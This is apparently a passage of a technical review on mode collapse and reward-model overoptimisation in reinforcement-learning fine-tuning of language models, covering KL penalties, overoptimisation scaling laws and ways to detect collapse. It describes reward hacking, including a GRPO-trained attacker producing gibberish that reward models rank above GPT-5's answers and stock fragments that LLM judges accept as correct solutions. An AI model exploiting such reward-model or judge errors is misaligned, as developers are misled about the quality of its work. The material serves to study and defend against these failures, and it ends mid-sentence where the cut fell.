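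Combining the best-of-batch rule with uncertainty about the reward produces a varied optimum. Suppose a user asks for a poem, with a 60% chance that they want a funny one and a 40% chance that they want a sad one. A poem scores 1 if it is the kind they want and 0 otherwise. Funny poems score 0.6 on average and sad ones 0.4, so ordinary training favours writing only funny poems.

Now let the policy write two poems independently, and score the pair by whichever poem suits the user better. If the policy writes a funny poem with probability $p$, the expected score is

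$$0.6\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+0.4\,\big[1-p^2\big].$$

Always writing funny poems still earns 0.6. The maximum is 0.76, at $p=0.6$, where the policy writes a funny poem with the same probability that the user wants one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a related result for any number of equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to a different output and 0 to everything else. When the batch has two or more outputs, the unique best policy divides its probability equally among the rewarded outputs. Their method can use other kinds of reward, but this proof does not cover them.

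The objective can also include a term that is not linear in the policy's probabilities, usually a KL penalty. Each further step towards collapse increases this penalty by more than the last. If the base model assigns equal probability to the eleven outputs in the earlier example, then with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy gives the top scorer about 10% of the probability and each of the others about 9%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the top scorer gets more than 99.9%. Any positive coefficient prevents exact collapse here, but a small one allows a policy that is practically indistinguishable from a collapsed one.

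A penalty on the similarity between outputs has a different weakness. *ProteinZero* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to a model that designs proteins, works out when such a penalty is enough without a KL term. Let $c(y^*,y')$ be the similarity between the top scorer and some alternative $y'$, equal to 1 if they are identical, and let $\alpha$ be the weight of the penalty. Putting everything on the top scorer is not optimal if, for some alternative,

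$$r(y^*)-r(y')<\alpha\,\big(1-c(y^*,y')\big).$$

With a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.025, which is more than the gap of 0.01 in the example, so the penalty would move the policy off the single output. But the right-hand side is fixed, so an adversarial output that scores far enough above all the others can still be the optimum. *ProteinZero* also warns that this kind of penalty may miss a collapse onto a few outputs whose embeddings point in opposite directions, because the embeddings cancel out in the average that the penalty uses.

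### Whether a single best answer is a fault

Korbak and colleagues claim that people would not want a model to write only one output even if it were the best one. This is hard to dispute for stories or jokes, but less obvious for translation or summarisation, where a user usually wants one good answer and never sees the others. Korbak and colleagues mention this objection themselves.

The objection is stronger for a model that makes decisions. If the reward is correct, a decision-maker gains nothing by sometimes choosing a worse action at random. If users want variety, a reward that ignores it is incomplete, and the obvious remedy is to reward variety. On this view, the randomness a model learned from web pages has no special value.

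Korbak and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is. Large language models' probabilities are often well calibrated, which makes the models safer to use when mistakes have serious consequences. A policy loses this calibration if it gives one answer a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. The loss is partly avoidable, since a model can also express its uncertainty in words.

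The other reply is that a model's most likely output is often poor, and that methods which draw many samples and use all of them do better. This is a good reason to keep variety in imperfect models, but a weak argument against collapse onto an output that really is the best. In translation, one sampling method picks the candidate that agrees best with the rest, and in question answering, another takes the most common final answer. Both need samples that differ, but the evidence for them comes from models whose most likely output was not the one with the highest reward. If the reward were perfect and the policy had fully optimised it, the most likely output would also be the best, and these methods could not improve on it.

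Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a reason to want the distribution for its own sake. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world, and a prompt as a condition on its predictions. For instance, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for an account of the outcome a year later. The range of accounts, and how often each occurs, would reflect the probabilities the model assigns. A collapsed policy would give the same account every time, so the user could not tell whether the model had assigned it near certainty or only slightly more probability than the alternatives. How much this matters depends on whether developers want a predictor or an assistant that acts.

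Lochab and colleagues argue for variety in a way that also applies to assistants. Suppose that some correct answers stop being acceptable after training, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If a policy always gives the same one of ten correct answers and that answer becomes unacceptable, every answer it gives is unacceptable. A policy that uses all ten equally still has 90% of its probability on acceptable answers after losing any one of them. They prove that spreading probability equally over the correct answers gives the best worst-case result.

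The same reasoning applies when an answer was bad from the start and the reward model failed to penalize it. If one of the eleven outputs in the example is adversarial, a policy that spreads its probability evenly will show it to about one user in eleven, while a collapsed policy will show it to everyone if it scores highest and to no one otherwise. Collapse worsens both the worst case and the average harm, because errors that raise an output's score also make it more likely to be the top scorer. If every output were equally likely to be the bad one, the average harm would be the same under both policies, and spreading would only avoid the worst case.

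## Why the top-scoring output is often a bad one

An output can top the reward model's ranking because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both are true to some degree. Write its score as

$$r = q + e,$$

where $q$ is the output's true quality, the score that would correctly predict human choices, and $e$ is the reward model's error. Over all outputs the errors may average out to zero. Among the highest scorers they don't, because a large positive error is one of the ways to get there.

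Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a simple case. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the average quality of outputs with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so on average 80% of a high score is quality and 20% is error. The best of a thousand such outputs scores about 3.6, of which 2.9 is quality. The best of a million scores 5.4, of which 4.4 is quality. The score overstates quality by more as the search widens, but the wider search still finds a better output. Gao and colleagues point out that quality would always rise with the score if this were the only kind of error, but in their experiments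 quality eventually fell.

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the top scorer will be bad only if those errors are larger on some outputs than on others. Errors with heavier tails can also make the top scorer bad. Suppose the example also includes some strange outputs that people would all rate at −5, and that the reward model's errors on these average zero with a standard deviation of 2.5.

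| Outputs of each kind | Best ordinary score | Best strange score | Quality of the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 4.6 | −5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −5 |

These are averages, and with 1,000 outputs of each kind, a strange one already scores highest fairly often. A developer who tried this reward model on a hundred of each would usually see a good one score highest. Training searches much more widely. Ziegler and colleagues' runs each scored two million outputs, and a policy also moves towards whatever has scored well so far, so it finds high scores faster than sampling that ignores past scores.

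### Errors far from the rated data

The reward model is likely to make larger errors on strange outputs because it is trained only on outputs that people compared, and most of those came from the base model or from a policy still close to it. On outputs unlike these, the score depends on how the reward model happens to generalize.

Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the rated data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and length then keeps adding to the score after it stops helping the reader. They had seen this in other experiments at OpenAI, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

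Smaller models may rely more on simple features such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this pattern for length in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in the objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature responsible.

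An output does not score higher just because it is unlike the rated data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave strings of 2,048 random tokens to an eight-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The strings scored −3.4 on average, while GPT-5's answers averaged +17.5. No string scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

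The researchers then searched for gibberish that would score well. An attacking language model wrote an answer to each prompt, and a fixed random scheme turned the answer into nonsense by replacing its tokens with others. The reward model scored the nonsense, and GRPO trained the attacker on those scores with no KL penalty. The average score rose from −18.2 at the start of training to +43.8 at the end, when all 800 test outputs (eight for each of 100 prompts) scored higher than the GPT-5 answers. Against a second reward model, built on a different language model, 93% of the outputs did.

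This resembles the strange outputs in the table. The reward model scores nearly all gibberish correctly, but a search can find gibberish on which its score is badly wrong. The experiment shows that such outputs exist and that the scores alone are enough to find them. However, swapping the tokens put the attacker far outside normal language from its first step, and an ordinary training run might never get near such outputs.

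### What the reward model learns from a pair

How well a set of ratings pins down the reward model depends partly on which outputs people compared. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum of features $f$ of the output. One comparison then moves the weights in the direction

$$(1-P)\,\big[f(\text{chosen})-f(\text{rejected})\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model had given to the recorded choice. Any feature that the two outputs share cancels out.

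Suppose a listener compares two unrelated tunes that differ in key, metre and melody, and one of them gets stuck on a note halfway through. The listener picks the tune that doesn't get stuck, and the update credits its key and metre along with everything else. Removing that false credit takes many more comparisons in which the rejected tune has those features. If both tunes continue the same opening, the key and metre cancel, and the update concentrates on the part where one tune gets stuck.

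Branwen paired unrelated tunes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He compared using pairs that share an opening to running an experiment on identical twins, which can need far fewer subjects than one on random people. The reasoning is sound, but he didn't test how many ratings it would have saved him. Shared openings also have a drawback he doesn't discuss. A policy that writes whole tunes has to choose an opening, but when both tunes in a pair have the same one, the ratings contain no information about which opening is better.

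He also suspected that the reward model might have memorised some quirk that separated the two tunes in each pair. Each tune appeared in only one comparison, so nothing forced the model to place all the tunes on a common scale. He pointed to GAN discriminators, which can be highly accurate on their training pictures but do no better than guessing on real pictures they have not seen. This is also conjecture, but if the reward model had the same problem, its scores for new tunes would have meant very little.

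### Why repetition can score well

Repetitive text can outscore good text, as it did in Branwen's runs. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found also consists largely of repeated fragments. Explanations of why reward models score such text highly are mostly guesswork.

If the base model seldom gets stuck, raters may see too few repetitive outputs for the reward model to learn to penalize them. This doesn't fit the folk tunes very well, since the model there got stuck often and a script automatically failed tunes that matched any of more than a hundred known patterns. However, when both tunes in a pair were broken, Branwen's rule was to record a tie, which trains the reward model to score the two equally but not to score either one low. Broken tunes made up most of his data by the end, so many of his comparisons may have been ties of this kind.

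The reward model may also reward some features each time they occur, so that repeating them raises the score. Suppose it has learned that notes belonging to the key are a good sign, and adds 0.05 for each. A varied 80-note tune in C major with 60 notes in the key gets 3.0 from this feature, while eighty Cs in a row get 4.0. The rule might still work well for the tunes people normally write. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the collapsed runs.

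Zhang and colleagues cut the adversarial outputs from one of their attacks short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores, pieces of 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, and the full 2,048 tokens averaged over +30. If each copy had added a similar amount, the score would have risen steadily, so the idea that the copies' scores add up explains that attack poorly. It could still be right for a simpler reward model.

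A small reward model may also learn to penalize particular loops without learning to penalize repetition in general. Branwen's seemed to do this, which would explain why each run ended in a slightly different loop. But the reward models in the gibberish experiments were more than sixty times as large, so size can't be the whole explanation. Their weakness was also less crude, as the winning outputs mixed fragments of several languages and computer code. The researchers did not test outputs that repeat a single word or note.

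### Fragments that work in any context

An adversarial output does the most damage when it works for every prompt. If a fragment adds a fixed bonus to any answer's score, the top-scoring output for each prompt is the best ordinary answer with the fragment attached, so different prompts still get different outputs. The result is worse if every output containing the fragment gets the same score, whatever the prompt and the rest of the output. For example, if the best ordinary answers to three prompts score 2, 3 and 4, a fragment that always scores 3.5 beats the first two. If it always scores 5, it beats all three, and the policy gains no reward by adapting its output to the prompt.

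Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found fragments close to this second kind by accident while training a policy on reasoning problems with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and the reward was 1 if it classified the response as correct and 0 otherwise. When one run collapsed, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them. The 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them.

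Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such fragments, some just a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of problems. None of the fragments answers a problem, so a sound judge would reject them all.

| Judge | Fragments accepted, on average | Highest rate for one fragment on one set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% |
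| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

With a judge near the top of this table, a policy can get more reward by collapsing than by solving problems. A policy that solves 60% of the problems gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that always writes a fragment the judge accepts 90% of the time gets 0.9.

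The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether they would accept fragments. On a sample of 500 responses, the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting fragments either. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest fragments, but its verdicts on real answers were nearly worthless. Acceptance rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again in the two largest models.

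Showing the judge the question seems to cause part of the problem. When the researchers gave it only the response and the reference answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model went from accepting 88% of fragments on school arithmetic problems to accepting none. On a set of general reasoning questions, the acceptance rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

These judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the results may not carry over to reward models that learn a numerical score from human comparisons. The gibberish experiments are the closest evidence for those models. The attacker trained on one set of prompts and succeeded on a different set, so what it learned was not specific to particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether one fixed text would succeed on every prompt.

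### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of how output quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken far too many human ratings, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the human and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

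They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and the base model's average gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

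The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond this second zero, the policy is worse than the model it started from, even though its proxy score is much higher.

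The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit is weaker evidence that they are right. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

With larger proxies, gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence, because in reinforcement learning $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew while $a$ stayed about the same. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters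 gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors outside its training data, and the earlier shortfall to selection among ordinary errors. This explanation is reasonable, but a curve of average rewards can't confirm it. The gold reward is also only a stand-in for human judgement. It came from the same general kind of network as the proxies, and the curves can't reveal mistakes that the two share. People's ratings of the outputs could start to fall before the gold reward does.

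The best-of-$n$ results also show that overoptimisation can occur without collapse onto a single output. Best-of-$n$ sampling never changes the base model, so an output with a base probability of $p$ is chosen with a probability of at most $np$. With $n$ at 60,000, an output with a base probability of one in a billion is chosen at most 6 times in 100,000. The chosen outputs therefore stay varied as long as the base model's outputs are, yet the gold reward still rises and then falls. In the PPO runs, the same falling curve could come from a policy that writes thousands of different bad answers or from one that writes the same bad answer every time.

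### Newer and larger reward models

The 2022 proxies are small by current standards, and there is little direct evidence on larger ones. The work on direct alignment algorithms found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted its policies, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result for such methods in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, consistent with the earlier trend. However, it still relies on the 2022 measurements for the effect of reward-model size.

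The closest recent repeat is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies were thus newer than those of 2022 but hardly larger. The study was mainly about how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

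$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues derive this from a model in which the qualities of different outputs are unrelated. An output that appears in no comparison then has average expected quality, so the policy gains nothing by favouring it. They prove that the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all outputs that would suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the data don't support moving further from the base model.

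For the folk tunes, $p$ is 1 because every tune answered the same prompt, and with Branwen's 7,429 hand-rated pairs the logarithm comes to about 9.6. He had set the target for the KL divergence at 25, more than twice that. The comparison is only suggestive, because a real reward model generalises from rated tunes to similar ones and so gets more out of each rating. The high target also can't fully explain the collapse, since a run with OpenAI's stronger KL penalty collapsed as well.

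The formula levels off and never turns down, so it can't be used to tell whether quality still declines with newer reward models. The attack by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence that these models still make serious errors. The reward models it targeted were more than twice the size of the largest proxy from 2022, yet they ranked gibberish above GPT-5's answers. But the attack used no KL penalty and didn't track a gold reward, so it doesn't show how far an ordinary training run could go before its outputs got worse.

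## How training reaches one output and stays there

An adversarial output can have the highest score and still be so rare that the policy has never produced it. Whether training converges on that output depends on how each update shifts probability between outputs.

### Popular outputs gain faster

The simplest policy to analyse is a table that holds one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible output to a single prompt. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

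$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Raising one logit makes that output more likely and all the others less likely. The expected reward $J$ changes with each logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J).$$

The bracketed term is the output's advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's current average. The factor $\pi_i$ comes from sampling, since an output that the policy samples a thousand times as often contributes a thousand times as many updates. How fast training raises an output's logit therefore depends on both how common the output already is and how well it scores.

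Suppose outputs A and B both score 1 and C scores 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average score is 0.4, so A and B have the same advantage of 0.6, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.18 and B's at 0.06. If training follows this gradient exactly, then by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 95% of the probability and B has 4%. A was three times as likely as B at the start and is now 24 times as likely, although their scores are equal.

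This effect weakens during training because the advantage of A and B equals C's probability, which shrinks toward zero. A eventually becomes 74 times as likely as B, but that takes nearly nine times as much training. If the policy started with only equally good outputs, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would never change.

The natural gradient removes the popularity factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, where the ordinary gradient measures how much the logits change. For the table, this cancels $\pi_i$, so each logit rises at a rate equal to the advantage, and the probabilities at time $t$ are

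$$\pi_i(t)=\frac{\pi_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_k \pi_k(0)\,e^{r_k t}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores now keep their starting probability ratio, but if one scores higher, the ratio compounds in its favor. This applies even to an output that starts out one ten-thousandth as likely as the policy's usual output but scores 0.2 higher.

| Time | Odds of the rare output against the usual one | Share of samples | Rise in average score |
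|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 23 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 0.002 |
| 46 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 0.198 |
| 92 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 0.2 |

The output stays below 1% for half the time it needs to match the alternatives, and then takes over. This would fit the log in which Branwen's training curves held steady for a long time and then abruptly collapsed, though a single log is weak evidence.

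Under the ordinary gradient at the same learning rate, the rare output would need about 25,000 units of time to catch up, because training would rarely sample it. PPO limits relative changes in probability, which roughly approximates the natural gradient, so real runs probably fall between the two cases. The table also leaves out that a language model shares parameters between outputs, so an update that favours one wedding story makes other wedding stories more likely too.

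### Is collapse inevitable?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute collapse in general to the popularity factor. They derive the ordinary-gradient equation above and conclude that maximizing expected reward drives a policy onto a few outcomes no matter how well it explores.

One experiment uses a small grid with two goals that have the same reward, with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time. In a larger grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of the probability on one region.

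A language model with four billion parameters was trained with GRPO on puzzles that have many valid answers. The reward was 1 for any valid answer, and a KL penalty kept the policy near the original model. After training, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid answers to puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for stacked blocks and 9.5% for logical expressions. Training that scaled down the reward for common answers raised coverage to roughly three to six times as much, so the model could produce more variety than it did after GRPO.

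These experiments are good evidence that training can narrow a policy even when the reward doesn't favor any one answer, but the claim that collapse is inevitable goes too far. According to the abstract, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows in proportion to the difference in their rewards. That is true of the natural gradient, which doesn't cause collapse among equally good outcomes. Sinha and colleagues also write that the starting values determine which outcome the policy collapses onto. But when scores differ, an exact gradient eventually moves the policy to the best outcome, however unlikely that outcome was at the start. Their equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which rules out exact collapse.

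Programs computed all the rewards in these experiments, so the surviving answers were valid. A learned reward model could give an adversarial output the same score as a good one. By the same arithmetic, the more common one would then gain probability faster, and a repetitive base model may already produce the adversarial output more often.

### Why runs can end on different outputs

The formulas describe an average over infinitely many samples, but a real run can only reinforce the outputs it samples. If an output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, about one in 560 batches will contain it when each batch has 18 outputs, as Branwen's did. With OpenAI's batches of 512, about one in 20 will. Each time the output appears, the update makes it more likely to appear again.

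Suppose a dozen adversarial outputs share the same high score. Training begins to reinforce whichever one the policy samples first. As the policy produces that output more often, the average score rises and the advantage of the other eleven shrinks. By the time the policy samples one of those, that output's advantage may be close to zero. A second run with different random draws could settle on another of the twelve.

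This may be why Branwen's runs ended on slightly different loops. But he retrained the reward model on new ratings between rounds, so the highest-scoring output may also have changed. Separating the two explanations would require repeating a run several times against the same frozen reward model and changing only the random draws.

Chance can also leave a policy on an output that doesn't have the top score. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) summarises two earlier theoretical results on softmax policies. Training converges to an optimal action with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients it can settle on a worse one, depending on the baseline. Suppose two outputs score 0.5 and 0.7 and the baseline is zero. Each update then makes the sampled output more likely, even if it is the worse one, so a run that samples the worse output several times at the start may reinforce it until the better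 one hardly ever appears.

### When the policy votes on its own answers

Chance matters most when the reward depends on what the policy samples. In one method for training on problems without reference answers, the policy answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward.

Take a problem with two possible answers, where the policy gives the first with probability $p$ and votes with three samples. A sample of the first answer loses the vote only if both other samples disagree, so its expected reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. For the second answer, the expected reward is $1-p^2$. The difference is

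$$\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]-\big[1-p^2\big]=2p-1.$$

The first answer leads by 0.2 when its probability is 60% and by 0.8 when it is 90%. The lead grows with the answer's probability, whether or not the answer is correct. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the same for any odd number of samples under GRPO's reward scaling. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, and from any other split the leading answer's probability rises towards 1.

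*PowerFlow* (2026) extends the proof to any number of possible answers and shows that the policy still converges to a single answer when each update includes a regularisation term. The proof assumes that the policy learns from exact expected rewards. *The Race Is Decided Early!* finds that when rewards are sampled, the answer the policy converges to is random even if the steps are small, so an answer that leads at the start can still lose. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) runs simulations that start from exactly balanced preferences, so that only sampling noise can cause a collapse, and estimates how the probability of collapse depends on the number of problems.

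The collapse can also spread from one problem to all of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that when an answer takes an early lead on a few prompts, it becomes more likely on the others, because all prompts share the model's parameters. It proves that a policy which gives every prompt the same answer is stable under GRPO with majority voting, as long as the KL penalty does not dominate the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and always earns the full reward because its answers always agree.

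A frozen reward model doesn't respond to popularity in this way, so these proofs don't apply directly to the folk tunes or the Reddit summaries. They still apply to part of the problem of adversarial outputs, because "0" earns the top score despite being about as worthless as a repeated note.

### Why the policy stays there

Once a policy writes the same output every time, every sample gets the same score. The average equals that score, so all the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the policy, however good or bad the output is.

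A policy close to collapse is nearly as stuck as a fully collapsed one. Suppose an alternative output scores one point higher than the dominant one but has a probability of one in a thousand. Under the ordinary gradient, the two become equally likely after about 500 units of time. If the alternative's probability is one in a million, this takes about 500,000.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this for real language models. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's outputs to a prompt receive, with all scores between −1 and 1. The size of the expected gradient for that prompt is then at most

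$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in an output and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. If the scores barely vary, the gradient is small, however low the scores are. They prove a similar result for PPO.

Their experiments concern the start of training. They tested GPT-2 and a small T5 model on seven datasets. In three of these, the model's outputs for many prompts all scored about equally badly before training. Reinforcement learning raised the scores on those prompts much less than on others. On a set of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial spread of a prompt's scores and the later change in its average score was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning.

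Razin and colleagues note that a policy which nearly always gives the same output, as in single-output collapse, is a special case of their theorem, but they think language models rarely get there. They found that a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem the theorem describes, while a short phase of supervised fine-tuning helped a lot. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Supervised examples come from outside the policy, so they can teach it outputs it would never have sampled. For that reason, fine-tuning is probably also the most reliable way to move a collapsed policy, though these experiments didn't start from one.

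GRPO's division by the standard deviation only partly offsets this, because a group must contain a rare improvement before the division can strengthen it. If the policy samples a better alternative with probability 1 in 10,000, about one in 1,250 groups of eight will contain it, and the other groups contribute nothing.

A rare output that scores slightly lower gets an equally strong push downwards. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this as a cause of collapse under majority voting. When 90% of a group agree, each majority answer gets an advantage of about 0.33 and each dissenting answer gets −3. At 99% agreement, the figures are about 0.1 and −10. The penalty on each dissenting answer is therefore largest when very few remain, and once the whole group agrees, every advantage is zero.

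### The dispute over the update equation

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that a single kind of rewarded event should change a policy by only a limited amount, and that methods like PPO set no limit.

In their example, a policy completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The advantage is the reward minus an estimate of the average reward, which in this example is just the most recent reward. The estimate starts at zero, so the first "wedding" has an advantage of 1. A "party" then has an advantage of −0.5 and lowers the estimate to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5. After four samples, the probability of "wedding" has risen from 50% to 88%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

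A commenter blamed the learning rate of the estimate and denied that swings in the advantage cause collapse. The advantage doesn't swing up and down when it is calculated from the true average. Turner answered that his proposed alternative converges at the same learning rate, so the swings did cause the collapse in his example.

Based on the table earlier in this section, the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5 times the probability of "party" when the baseline is the true average. This is positive as long as "party" has any probability, so the logit for "wedding" still grows without limit, but more and more slowly. The commenter is therefore right that collapse doesn't need a fluctuating estimate. But the larger claim still holds, because a fixed difference in reward can keep reinforcing one output forever.

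Turner's alternative subtracts an estimate of the reward for the particular word chosen. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches the word's reward of 1, choosing it again has no further effect on the policy, which in the example settles at about 62% "wedding". Einhorn tested the method with a tiny transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned to play only the best strategy. The alternative kept a mixture of strategies, but the results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards random play. An attempt to compare the two methods on pretrained language models failed because the models never learned the task, a text adventure game.

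Another commenter objected that if one action saves a life and the other is murder, anyone would want total collapse onto the first. Limiting collapse makes more sense when the reward model has exploitable errors, because the limit would also apply to the adversarial output. But it would not help much against a large error. In Turner and Einhorn's example of an action with a hugely inflated reward, the alternative still gives that action 99.98% of the probability.

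### Detecting collapse during training

In the growth example, the average score rises by 0.2 and then levels off, as it would in a successful run. Checks on individual outputs can also look normal during a collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a study of deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

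Comparing samples can reveal the problem much earlier than tracking the average score. At time 23 in the example, the average score has risen by only 0.002, too little to notice on a noisy curve. But 500 samples for that prompt would include about five copies of the same text, and long outputs almost never repeat by chance. Ordinary training samples each prompt only a few times, so developers would need to sample a fixed set of prompts many times each at every checkpoint.

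| Measure | Sign of collapse | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of whole outputs | Falls towards zero | One plot told in many different words |
| Share of unique samples | Falls well below 100% | Templates with a part that varies |
| Size when compressed together | Little larger than one output | Paraphrases |
| Similarity of embeddings | Rises across samples | Likenesses that the embedding doesn't capture |
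| Spread of scores for one prompt | Falls towards zero | Collapse onto a template whose details affect the score |

Entropy takes the least extra compute of these measures because training code already computes the probabilities it needs. The average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over a set of samples is an unbiased estimate of it. The spread of scores also takes little extra compute, but it can fall harmlessly, for example when the policy learns to write many different answers that all deserve the same score.

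To measure compressibility, a developer can compress all the samples for a prompt as one file and divide the compressed file's size by the total size of the samples compressed separately. The result is close to 1 for unrelated texts and close to 0.01 for a hundred identical long ones. Gzip compares text only with about the previous 32,000 characters, so it can't find repetition between longer outputs.

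If a program can recognise equivalent answers, researchers can plot the number of distinct answers against the number of samples. Sinha and colleagues did this for their puzzles and found that GRPO's curve soon flattened, while their own method's kept rising.

Developers need to compare all these figures with the base model's on the same prompts, since a question with one right answer should produce similar outputs even without collapse. They also need to compare samples from different prompts, to distinguish one output per prompt from one output for every prompt. None of these measures shows whether a repeated output is good or adversarial, so someone still has to read a few samples.

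## What the KL penalty prevents and where it fails

The KL penalty is the usual defence against collapse. With it, the optimal policy is a distribution over outputs rather than a single output. This distribution has a simple formula, which shows when the optimum puts so much probability on one output that it is indistinguishable in practice from a collapsed policy.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

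For a single prompt, the policy now maximises
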